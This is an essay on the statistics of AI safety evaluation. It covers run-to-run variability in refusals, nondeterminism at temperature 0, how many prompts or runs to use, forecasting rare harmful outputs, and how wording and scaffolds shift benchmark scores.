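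Monson and colleagues (1982) offered an explanation less favourable to averaging for why averages correlate well with traits. The more situations an average covers, the more likely it is to include at least one in which the trait strongly affects behaviour. They showed that once a set contained one such situation, adding others did not raise the correlation with the trait. An evaluator whose ten-test safety battery predicts some outcome should therefore check whether one test accounts for all of the battery's predictive power. If so, she could drop the other nine and study why that one predicts the outcome.

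*Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* concludes that both sides of the debate were right. Traits predict poorly what a person does at a given moment, but they describe her typical behaviour over long stretches very well. However, people's surroundings also repeat. Someone who spends every weekday in the same quiet office may have a very stable average that would change if she took a job in a bar. A long record gives a good forecast only while the mix of situations stays roughly the same, and a company can suddenly change the mix of situations an AI system faces by putting it into a new product.

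### Tasks and raters in school assessments

Schools began to replace multiple-choice questions with performance assessments, in which pupils carry out a task such as a science experiment and a rater scores the work. Shavelson, Baxter and Gao (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, used generalizability theory to compare the sources of error in these scores. They found that the choice of task caused far more error than disagreement between raters, which had been an obvious worry. Pupils who did well on one task often did badly on another, so a reliable score in mathematics or science required a large number of tasks.

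As with Mary Smith's essays, adding raters does little to make up for having too few tasks. But the ranking of error sources may be different for AI. In the safety benchmark that Messing analysed, the judge was the largest source of variance, perhaps because people agree more readily on whether an experiment worked than on whether a reply is harmful.

### Test-takers without memories, and with the same parents

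Epstein needed a month to collect 30 observations per person. He could not have asked the same question 30 times in an afternoon, because people remember their earlier answers, get bored and try to be consistent. An evaluator can start a language model afresh for every run, with no trace of the previous one, and repeat a request thousands of times. She can then find out whether a model's different results on two requests come from chance or from the requests, which Hartshorne and May could not learn from their correlations. (An agent that keeps notes between sessions needs its notes wiped first.)

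A researcher testing an AI model can change one detail of a test and keep everything else the same, for example by reordering the options in a multiple-choice question and observing the effect on the same model. Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, count this as an advantage over psychology. A psychologist who does this with a child has to either account for the child's memory of the first version or test a second child.

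Comparisons between AI models rest on weaker evidence because the models are often related, whereas Hartshorne and May tested thousands of separate children. Developers commonly take a pretrained model, which has already learned from a huge body of text, and train it further for their own purposes. Sühr and colleagues report that a public leaderboard on the website Hugging Face listed about 4,500 models, many of which came from very few pretrained ones.

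Suppose an evaluator gives two safety tests to 60 models, 20 descended from each of three ancestors, and the descendants of one ancestor refuse more requests of every kind. The two tests will correlate across the 60 models even if they are uncorrelated within each group of 20. Her sample is closer to three independent observations than 60, so the usual error bar on the correlation will be much too narrow.

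In AI testing, it isn't obvious what counts as one test-taker. Sühr and colleagues note that some researchers treat a model as an individual, while others compare the spread of its answers with the spread across a human population. A few lines of instructions can also make the same model answer like a cautious accountant or a reckless gambler. Unlike a psychologist testing children, an evaluator therefore has to either state which instructions she is testing or sample several sets and treat them as another facet.

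### The objection to using human tests

Sühr and colleagues compare giving a personality test to a language model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The device may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. Psychologists choose the questions in a personality test by checking how answers vary together in a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. In the simplest model,

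answer to a question = baseline + loading × trait + noise

where the loading is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. For scores to be comparable between two groups, anyone with the same level of the trait should have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Statisticians call this measurement invariance. If the loadings differ between people and models, the same total can mean different things.

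Researchers commonly give a model a questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits, find an average score close to the human one, and conclude that the model has a human-like personality. Sühr and colleagues explain that a model can easily get such a score by accident. On one such questionnaire, human averages for the five traits lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Half the questions are scored in reverse, so agreeing with "I am outgoing" raises the score for extraversion and agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers it. A model that strongly agrees with both gets a 5 and a 1, which average 3, so a model that agrees with everything scores close to the human averages. Some fairly large models do seem to answer this way.

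Researchers have also given models questionnaires about Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and an unremarkable score could reassure people for equally bad reasons. Evaluators also can't assume measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same thing in different models. For example, if a developer trains its model on requests that closely resemble a public safety test, the model's refusals on that test become weaker evidence of how it treats other harmful requests.

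Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, share many of these worries. They note that reversing the order of the questions can substantially change a model's answers to a personality questionnaire. But they distinguish psychologists' tests for people from the methods for building and checking tests, and they want to use those methods to measure whatever attributes AI systems turn out to have, "be they human-like or not". Sühr and colleagues also suggest that new tests for AI might build on existing psychometric frameworks, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

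Wang and colleagues assume that a fairly small number of underlying attributes can explain a wide range of an AI system's behaviour. The trait side makes the same assumption, and the honesty studies are a reason to test it before relying on it. Reliability theory works without it, though it does require repeated measurements and a decision about which requests, wordings and judges count. When a bank checks whether a chatbot responds unsafely to more than 5% of harmful requests, the rate is an average over those requests, and its error bar doesn't depend on whether the chatbot has anything like a human character. To call the chatbot honest, the bank would also have to show that the behaviours it tested belong together, as Allport asked of Hartshorne and May.

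## Experiments that repeat the same prompt

The simplest way to vary a safety test is to change only the random draw that produces the model's response. The evaluator sends the same request again to a fresh copy of the model and checks whether the verdict is the same. If it often differs, the score on a benchmark that runs each request once depends partly on chance.

### 876 harmful requests, twenty times each

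In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave four open models 876 harmful requests from two public collections. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, whose names end with their size in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model received each request at four temperatures between 0 and 1, with five random seeds per temperature. A seed is the number that starts off the random draws, so a new seed gives a new run. A language model then labelled all 70,080 responses as refusal, partial help or compliance.

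The verdict changed at least once in twenty runs for 18% of the requests with Gemma and for 26% to 28% with the other three models. This measure is sensitive, because one partial answer among nineteen refusals counts as a change, and adding runs can only raise the figure. A stricter measure, which counts only requests where fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed, gives a range of 7% to 12%. Some changes were only between refusing and partly helping, and if partial help counts as safe, the average share of requests with a changed verdict falls from 25% to 11%.

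Most benchmarks use a single temperature, so comparing runs at the same temperature is more relevant to them. Over five seeds, the verdict changed for 5% to 12% of requests at temperature 0 and for 13% to 24% at temperature 1, depending on the model. For Llama, Larsen also found that one run gave the same verdict as the majority of the five 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

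Both figures slightly overstate how reliable a single run is, because that run is one of the five used to determine the majority. If a model refused a request in exactly half its runs, one run would not help predict the next, but a single run would still agree with the majority of five 69% of the time.

A majority vote is also a strange standard for a safety test. If a model helps with a scam in two runs out of five, the majority result is a refusal, and the two failures look like measurement errors. Suppose the model had a 40% chance of helping in each run of every request. Testing each request once would give a failure rate of about 40%, but taking a majority vote over a hundred runs per request would give nearly 0%. Larsen recommends voting for high-stakes decisions, but an evaluator who wants a failure rate should average the runs.

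Most of the requests that were unstable for Llama, meaning that fewer than 16 of 20 runs agreed, asked for copyrighted text. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found 112 of this kind, about 100 of which were unstable. Only a few percent of the other requests were unstable, and none of the 15 about self-harm were. Llama seems to have had no consistent policy on reproducing passages from books, but this is a poor basis for saying that it responds inconsistently to dangerous requests in general.

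The judge also caused some of the changes. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, but the judge still gave mixed verdicts on nine of those requests. So the judge alone caused at least nine of that model's 81 changes, or 11%. The real share could be much larger, since this check works only where all five responses match. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other 722 requests, it alone would have produced about 40 more mixed verdicts, and could then account for more than half of the 81 changes. The same check on Llama found one mixed verdict in 643 requests.

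Larsen did not test frontier models, the most capable systems available at the time. The October 2026 revision of the paper lists this as a limitation. The 18% to 28% range may not apply to leading commercial models, which would need their own tests.

### Why answers change at temperature 0

Replies can vary even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the likeliest next word, because of how computers add.

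A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each step, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model does a huge number of additions for every word, and the software splits them up in whatever way is fastest.

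Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of the variation to how busy the server is. The number of requests that the server processes together in a batch varies, and this changes the fastest way to split up the additions, which in turn changes the rounding. The server would give the same output if it received exactly the same set of requests, but a user cannot control what other people send. The rounding differences are usually too small to matter, but they can change which word the model picks when two are almost tied, and the rest of the reply then follows from a different word.

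The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). At the next token, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The lab then rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 replies were identical.

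LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names varying batch sizes as the largest source of variation. The team added a repeatable mode to SGLang, its software for running models, but users have to switch it on, probably because it is slow. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 when its output had to be repeatable. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a single request that needed repeatable output forced its whole batch onto the slower method and cut the server's throughput by 56%.

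Outputs can also vary for reasons other than batching. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) looked at requests sent one at a time, so that no other user's traffic could interfere. Servers often store part of their work on one request and reuse it when another request begins the same way, which also changes how the computation is split. The paper cites an earlier study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed. There is less evidence for closed commercial models, but *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that thousands of fixed-seed completions from OpenAI's service rarely diverged, and did so at only a few positions in the text.

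Rerunning a safety test at temperature 0 therefore mostly samples variation caused by other traffic on the server, which changes the result only for requests where the model was already close to a tie. The reruns can also hide how close the tie was. Suppose a model's reply to some request would open with "Sorry" with probability 51% and "Sure" with probability 49%, and the opening decides the rest. At temperature 0 the model refuses practically every time, and a thousand reruns might show no failure. In a product that runs at temperature 1, it complies almost half the time. If the probabilities were reversed, the test would show failure practically every time, although users would see it only about half the time.

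Raising the temperature can therefore move the average failure rate in either direction. In Larsen's data, full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, though Larsen suspects that some replies were too incoherent to help anyone.

### Whether a few runs understate the risk

The other main study of repeated prompts, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), found that the failure rate rose with temperature. Broadwater ran each prompt 100 times at each temperature on one small model, Gemma 3N E4B. The model failed in about 5.5% of runs at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.

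Broadwater then compared that model with GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen 2.5 7B on about 225 prompts, five from each risk category of the AIR-BENCH 2024 benchmark. To imitate ordinary benchmarking, Broadwater first ran each prompt three times on each model at temperature 0. Three of the models failed in roughly 7% to 11% of runs and the fourth in about 32%. Failures were heavily clustered, since 82% of prompt-model pairs had none, while several prompts produced failures all three times. The models then answered the same prompts 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Broadwater reports that models with similar benchmark scores had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two on these longer tests, and that some changed places in the ranking.

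Broadwater concludes that testing with few runs systematically underestimates the risk. As a statement about the average failure rate, this is wrong. Take a prompt that fails in 5% of runs:

| Runs | Average observed failure rate | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 5% | 14% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% |
| 100 | 5% | 99% |

If a prompt fails 5% of the time, a single run will show a failure rate of either 0% or 100%. But running a thousand such prompts once each will give about 50 failures, which matches the true rate. More runs make the estimate for each prompt more precise but don't change its expected value, so only the right-hand column grows. Broadwater has a point in that an evaluator who calls a prompt safe because it has not failed yet will clear far too many prompts after three runs.

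If the average rises with the number of runs while the settings stay the same, the cause must be chance or a change in something else, such as the scoring. Scoring may partly explain why models with similar benchmark scores had different failure rates. The benchmark-style score used three levels, with half marks for some responses, and Broadwater cautions that the two results are not directly equivalent. The models also differed in the three-run test, where one failed about three times as often as the others.

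*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes an experiment with 313 harmful requests, each run 10,000 times at temperature 1. In a single response at temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful output for 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 runs, it had done so at least once for 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The number of runs can also change how models rank. Qwen 2.5 7B matched Llama's 1.6% in the single-response test but reached 63.9% after 10,000 runs.

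Counting requests that ever fail is sensitive to judge errors, because one wrong verdict in 10,000 is enough to count a safe request as a failure. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe response in every 10,000, about 63% of requests with only safe responses would get at least one flag. The Olmo result is somewhat reassuring because 82% of its requests had no flags. The judge's false alarm rate on that model's responses can hardly have averaged more than one in 50,000. The other models' responses may have been harder to judge, so part of Llama's 74% could still be due to judge error.

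### When noise between runs is too small to matter

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, reached a much less alarming conclusion about repetition. They gave AI agents 64 software and research tasks in which the user's instruction left out requirements the agent could have found in the project's files. An agent's score was the share of requirements its work met. They repeated the entire evaluation three times for two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

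The scores had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 4.3 points between repeats. The gaps in the paper's main comparisons are at least 15.7 points, for example between agents told to follow the instruction literally and agents told to treat it as evidence of what the user needs. Liu and colleagues write that "Seed noise moves no conclusion", and they are right about those comparisons. Averaging over 64 tasks had already removed most of the run-to-run noise.

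The variation between repeats is not small compared with some of the differences in the paper. Three models scored 66.3, 68.8 and 69.4 on their first submission, which is too close to rank them from one evaluation each. Adding a planning step raised GPT-5.6-Luna's score by 4.3 points, but this gain could easily be luck. That model's first-submission score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across repeats, so the difference between two single evaluations would have a standard deviation of about 3.8 points. The 2.7 figure is itself a very rough estimate because it comes from only three repeats.

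These were not safety tests, and the differences that matter in safety are often much smaller. A bank with a 5% limit, for example, can use a model at 4% but not one at 7%. Whether an evaluator needs repeats therefore depends on how small a difference she has to detect, and she can run a small pilot to measure how much her results vary before she commits the whole budget.

### More items or more runs

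An evaluator who can do 10,000 runs could send the model 10,000 different requests once each, or 100 requests 100 times each. The better choice depends on how similar the results are when the same request is repeated.

The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures this. It is the correlation between the verdicts of two runs of the same prompt, across all the prompts. It is 0 if every prompt has the same chance of failure, and 1 if every prompt either always fails or never does. A test of n prompts with m runs each gives an average failure rate as precise as this number of independent trials:

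n m / (1 + (m − 1) ρ)

With 100 prompts, 100 runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the test is worth 10,000 / 50.5, or about 198 independent trials. The evaluator has paid for 10,000 runs and got the precision of 198 different requests run once. Most of the waste comes late. One run per prompt is worth 100 trials, two are worth 133 and ten are worth 182, so the last 9,000 runs add the equivalent of 16 trials. Even endless runs would bring the total only to 200. (The invented 400-request test with one judge also had a within-prompt correlation of 0.5, which is why running each of its requests ten times helped so little.)

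If she wants the average failure rate over all requests of some kind, and new requests cost nothing, she should always buy more items and run each one once. Good items do cost something, though. An expert may have to write a request about laboratory safety, and another may have to check it. If an item costs C times as much as a run, including the cost of judging the run, the most economical number of runs per item is

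√(C (1 − ρ) / ρ)

For instance, if an item costs £20 and a run costs 20p, then C is 100. She should run each item ten times if the correlation is 0.5, but three times is enough if it is 0.9, because the repeats then mostly duplicate each other. If an agent works for hours on every attempt, a run may cost more than the item, and one run per item is usually best.

Repeating the same prompts is more useful than adding new ones when the evaluator cares about those particular prompts. For example, a developer may want to know whether an update has fixed a list of prompts that caused trouble in the past, which new prompts can't show. A hundred runs of one prompt would estimate a failure rate of 10% to within about six percentage points, but distinguishing 1% from 2% would take thousands of runs. Repeated runs are also the only way to find out whether a model fails almost every time on a few prompts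 or occasionally on all of them. If failures are not too rare, running a few hundred prompts twice each gives a usable estimate of the correlation between runs of the same prompt, which the evaluator can use to plan the rest of the test.

### What a test with no failures can rule out

If an evaluator runs a test 1,000 times and sees no failures, the failure rate is unlikely to be high, though it may not be zero. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 runs. A single failure would raise the limit to about 4.7/n.

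To get the limit down to 1 in 10,000, she needs 30,000 clean runs, and even that rate means 100 expected failures in a million uses. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies harmful outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, where plain repeated sampling is not feasible. By the same rule, getting the limit down to 1 in a billion would take three billion clean runs.

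The rule of 3/n also assumes independent runs, and repeated prompts violate that assumption. If the 10,000 clean runs come from 100 prompts with 100 runs each, treating them all as independent gives an upper limit of 0.03%. Using 198 trials in place of 10,000 gives a limit of 1.5%, fifty times as high.

The figure of 198 is exact for the standard error of an average but only a rule of thumb for a test with no failures, where the limit depends on how failures are spread over prompts. If each prompt always fails or never does, the test amounts to 100 trials and the limit is 3%. If the prompts' failure rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for proportions, with the correlation still at 0.5, the limit is about 0.6%. A test with no failures can't show which case applies, because the evaluator can't see whether failures cluster. She has to take the correlation from earlier tests or similar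 models, or else claim no more than her number of different prompts can support.

### Forecasting from a small test to large-scale use

A test with no failures still contains information beyond the failure count. A model may refuse two requests every time, yet be a thousand times more likely to comply with one than the other. Jones and colleagues use this in their forecasting method, which starts from each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour.

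The method uses only the requests with the highest elicitation probabilities to estimate how quickly the maximum grows as the test gets larger. Suppose, as an invented example, that an evaluator has 1,000 requests. One in a hundred has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁴, and one in a thousand has one above 10⁻³. Going from one in a hundred to one in a thousand shrinks the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that each further factor of ten will do the same, so the exponent falls to 2.25 and then to about 1.69. Although failures were rare in the test, the worst of 10,000 requests should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 0.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 2%.

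Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are. They then fit a straight line to these points and extend it. The justification comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three patterns, one of which gives a straight line on this plot.

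The researchers tested the forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, mostly with models from Anthropic's Claude family. For each of 19 substances, they generated 100,000 requests, made forecasts from a small part of them and checked those forecasts against the rest. When they used 900 requests to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the worst request were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have been off by a factor of thousands on average, although many of the probabilities were so small that even a large ratio meant a small absolute difference.

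Forecasts that are too low are worse for safety than forecasts that are too high. The forecasts of the worst request were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword directly from the model. In a smaller check, they sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for the keyword anywhere in the text. In that check, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst request would succeed in more than half its runs.

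None of the forecasts covered more than a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, since checking a larger increase would mean generating millions or billions of requests. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue beyond that range, but they have no data there. They also drew the test requests and the simulated deployment requests from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask as they learn what a model can do.

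Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the same forecast on real users' messages to a chatbot, all marked as toxic in the dataset. They forecast a mild behaviour, a response that begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they picked because the error was large, a forecast from 250 messages to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

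They identify two assumptions that can fail. One is that the line stays straight. The forecast will be too low if the highest scores climb faster than the line, and too high if they climb more slowly. The other is that the test includes the kinds of request that cause the worst failures. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with something it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompts, but ten billion uses will contain about a hundred. Even a line that fits the test scores well would then describe only ordinary prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if scores on common prompts carry little information about scores on rare ones, no method that uses only common prompts can forecast the rare scores.

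They also found that random noise tends to push the forecast too high in the usual set-up. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that fewer than half of their forecasts were too low. The noise gives some protection against low forecasts when the test is representative, but it was not enough on the toxic messages.

To make the forecast more accurate, Schwarzer and Niekum train the model so that its worst failures fall near the line that a small test would predict. They block any change that would improve the forecast by making the model riskier. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. However, the training uses a much larger set of prompts than the test, and that set presumably has to include some of the rare kind for the model to learn from them. A developer who has never thought of a particular kind of request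 can't put it in either set.

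## Experiments that change the wording or format of a test

To measure how wording and format affect a model's answers, experimenters write several versions of each test item that ask for the same thing, give them all to the same model, and compare the scores. Running one prompt a thousand times can't measure this effect. Experimenters might rephrase a question, add typos, reorder the options in a multiple-choice question, or remove the options and ask for an answer in words. They can also keep the question the same and change the software around the model.

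Sclar and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2024. Messing reports that in their tests, models' accuracy varied by 76 percentage points when only the formatting changed. Researchers have since disagreed about how much of this variation comes from weaknesses in the models and how much from the tests.

### Checking that two versions ask the same thing

If a typo turns "million" into "billion" in an arithmetic problem, the right answer changes, so a model that answers differently is not inconsistent. Messing requires wording variants to keep the same task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. By this rule, a multiple-choice question and its open-ended version are two different tests. Two requests that differ in what is at stake or who benefits are also different tests, because the situation has changed as well as the words.

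Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, count two versions of a question as equivalent if the same answer is still correct and nothing needed to find it is missing. They checked the four changes most likely to break this equivalence, which were adding typos, deleting small words, merging words and splitting them. For each change on each of six benchmarks, three experts reviewed 35 examples and a language model reviewed 100. The model found only five damaged questions in 2,400. Deleting "of" or "to", for instance, could leave the relation between two quantities unclear. The true number is probably higher, since the experts and the model disagreed on 6% of the examples. The model flagged so few questions that most disagreements were presumably over ones only the experts considered damaged.

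Requests for harmful help have no answer key, so this check can't be applied to them directly. Evaluators could instead ask people whether full answers to both versions would be equally harmful.

### Typos, padding and paraphrases

Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families on six multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost with the most damaging version in each group, averaged over the benchmarks.

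| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Six open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, odd spacing and other changes to words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.1 to 9.4 |
| Spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 to 21.6 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 to 14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 to 1.2 |

Each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo, and few users make that many. Paraphrasing the questions hardly lowered performance, except for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. However, a language model wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that it may have made the questions easier by using more standard language.

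A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, although even a swap between two nearly tied models counts. Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in right and wrong answers comes from changing the version and how much comes from differences in question difficulty. Changing the version accounts for about half of the variation in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits because they include chance variation, as each version ran only once.

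The average score can be stable even when wording accounts for half the variance by this measure. Suppose a model always gets 250 of 1,000 questions right and another 250 wrong, while its result on each of the remaining 500 is a coin toss every time the wording changes. Wording then accounts for half the variance, but the questions that flip one way largely cancel those that flip the other way, so the average stays near 50% and typically moves by about one point. An evaluator who wants an overall failure rate can tolerate this instability, but one who wants to know whether a particular request is safe cannot.

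### Scaffolds that remove the answer options

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) changed the software around the model, called a scaffold, and measured the effect on safety benchmarks. Six models answered questions about social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), both directly and through three scaffolds. ReAct has the model write out its reasoning as it works, and a multi-agent scaffold has several agents work on the answer. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends them to separate workers, and combines the replies.

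Gringras registered the predictions publicly before running the experiment. According to an earlier write-up, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, three of the five predictions about the direction of effects were wrong:

- The multi-agent scaffold made needless refusals rarer, when Gringras had expected more of them.
- Map-reduce lowered scores by 19.5 points on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Gringras had expected the scaffolds to leave unchanged.
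- Safety did not decline gradually as the scaffolds became more complex, but dropped in one step.

Across all models and benchmarks, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the safety score by 0.8 points, while map-reduce lowered it by 7.3. Gringras traced the calls within the map-reduce scaffold and found that it dropped the answer options when it split up the questions. The workers therefore answered open questions, and a final call had to match their replies to options the workers had never seen. Restoring the options recovered between 40% and 89% of the loss, according to the write-up. Much of the apparent drop in the models' safety was therefore due to a change in the test's format.

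This led Gringras to compare the two formats in an exploratory experiment with five models. Removing the answer options raised the share of non-sycophantic answers by 19.6 points and the score on BBQ, the bias benchmark, by 4.8 points. The write-up had reported a BBQ gap of 16.2 points. Removing the options lowered the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, by 9.2 points and did not clearly change scores on a test of factual recall.

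Some of these gaps may come from the scoring, because a program read the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open ones. The write-up argues that leniency by the judge can't be the whole explanation, since MMLU scores fell on the open questions. But those scores could easily have fallen even with a somewhat lenient judge, because the models could no longer eliminate wrong options. The later paper claims only that the two procedures give different numbers, not that the models are safer in one format.

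A scaffold can also change different models' scores in opposite directions, which an average over models obscures. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. An evaluator therefore can't use a scaffold's measured effect on one model to correct another model's score.

Messing analysed results from 17 models under six scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, and found a smaller effect of this kind. Besides raising or lowering scores overall, the scaffolds favoured some models over others, typically by 3.5 points. The leaderboard's published error bars cover only reruns of the same tasks, and they don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. When Messing added the variation between tasks and scaffolds, the error bars overlapped for all 16 pairs.

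### Rigid scoring and vague instructions

Other researchers attribute much of the apparent sensitivity to how the tests are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 wordings and scored the results in two ways. The traditional method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers, without using a written reply. In the alternative method, a language model judged whether the written reply matched the correct answer. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of one model, Gemma-2, had a standard deviation across wordings of 28 points under the traditional method and 0.5 points under the judge.

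Hua and colleagues scored answers to mathematics problems with a conventional program that could recognise equivalent expressions, and the results were about as stable as with the judge, so the judge was not essential.

Differences in scoring software can also change the results of identical tests. In late 2024, government institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore ran the same mathematics benchmark on the same model and got different results. According to *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, the institutes traced the difference to how their programs extracted answers and how long they allowed replies to be.

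In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) instead point to vague prompts as an explanation for prompt sensitivity. They list Sclar and colleagues among the researchers whose prompts didn't describe the task. They gave small Llama models ten minimal prompts and ten that stated the task and the allowed answers. With instructions, the standard deviation of Llama 3.1's accuracy on MMLU fell from 14.4 points to 0.6.

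With the minimal prompts, the models often gave the allowed answers probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The scorer then had to choose among answers that the model was very unlikely to give. But the models had often computed the right answer anyway. Pecher and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity, and it could usually recover the right answer from the middle layers, whichever kind of prompt they used.

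Instructions did not always help, and they often lowered accuracy on a task of sorting news stories. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt helped most consistently.

### Why the estimates differ

A change in wording can seem to have an enormous effect if it breaks the scoring, as Messing found with the MMLU prompt that didn't ask for a letter. The risk is greatest with closed answers and a rigid scorer, since a correct reply in the wrong form counts as a failure. The form of a reply matters less when a competent judge reads open answers. In Gringras's experiment, switching from closed to open answers moved safety scores by up to 20 points, but that switch changes the test itself, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that paraphrases matter little.

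Progress in the models also explains some of the disagreement. Padding lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 by less than two points, while the same padding lowered one small Llama model's score by more than 21. But typos lowered the two newer models' scores about as much as the open models' scores, so newer models are not better in every respect. Both have since had successors, which may behave differently.

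The studies also measure different things. Romanou and colleagues count answers that flip on individual questions, while Hua and colleagues mostly look at the average score, so both findings can hold for the same model. In Hua and colleagues' human check of Gemma-2 on the science questions, the answers to 14% of questions changed between right and wrong at least once over the 12 wordings, but the model's average accuracy on that benchmark hardly changed.

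Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, apply generalizability theory and treat prompts as one facet among several. They had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils learned. The choice of prompting method by itself explained about 2% of the variation in error, but the 95% interval runs from 0% to 58%, so the study can't rule out a large effect. The combination of a particular prompt with a particular model and transcript explained another 14%, so, as with the flipped exam answers, a prompt that makes little difference on average can matter a good deal in a single case.

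Most of this evidence comes from exam questions and classroom ratings, and it may not carry over to refusals. Messing attributes less than 0.5% of the variation on the safety benchmark AILuminate to wording, but he varied the wording of the judge's instructions, not of the harmful requests.

### Averaging over versions when only one is in use

Averaging over several wordings makes an estimate more stable in a way that repeating one wording can't. In Messing's experiment on MMLU, which had a pool of 200 questions, the estimate from a single wording stopped improving once all 200 had been used. Using the rest of a large budget on other wordings instead roughly halved the error.

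Averaging over several wordings also leaves less room for cheating. Suppose the choice of wording typically shifts a score by 2 points, and a developer privately tries ten wordings and publishes the best result. The published score will be about 3 points too high on average. If the rules require each result to be an average over four wordings, the typical shift falls to 1 point, and the gain from picking the best of ten results falls to about 1.5 points.

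A model's average failure rate across several sets of standing instructions may differ from its rate under the set used in the actual product. Suppose a bank's model fails on 1% of harmful requests under nine sets of instructions and on 21% under a tenth. The average is 3%, which is below the bank's limit of 5%. But if the bank's chatbot runs with the tenth set, it will fail on 21% of the harmful requests it receives.

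Users choose their own wording, so the bank should sample many ways of phrasing a request and report the worst of them separately. The bank itself chooses the standing instructions, the scaffold and the answer format (fixed facets in generalizability theory), so most of the test should use them exactly as the product will.

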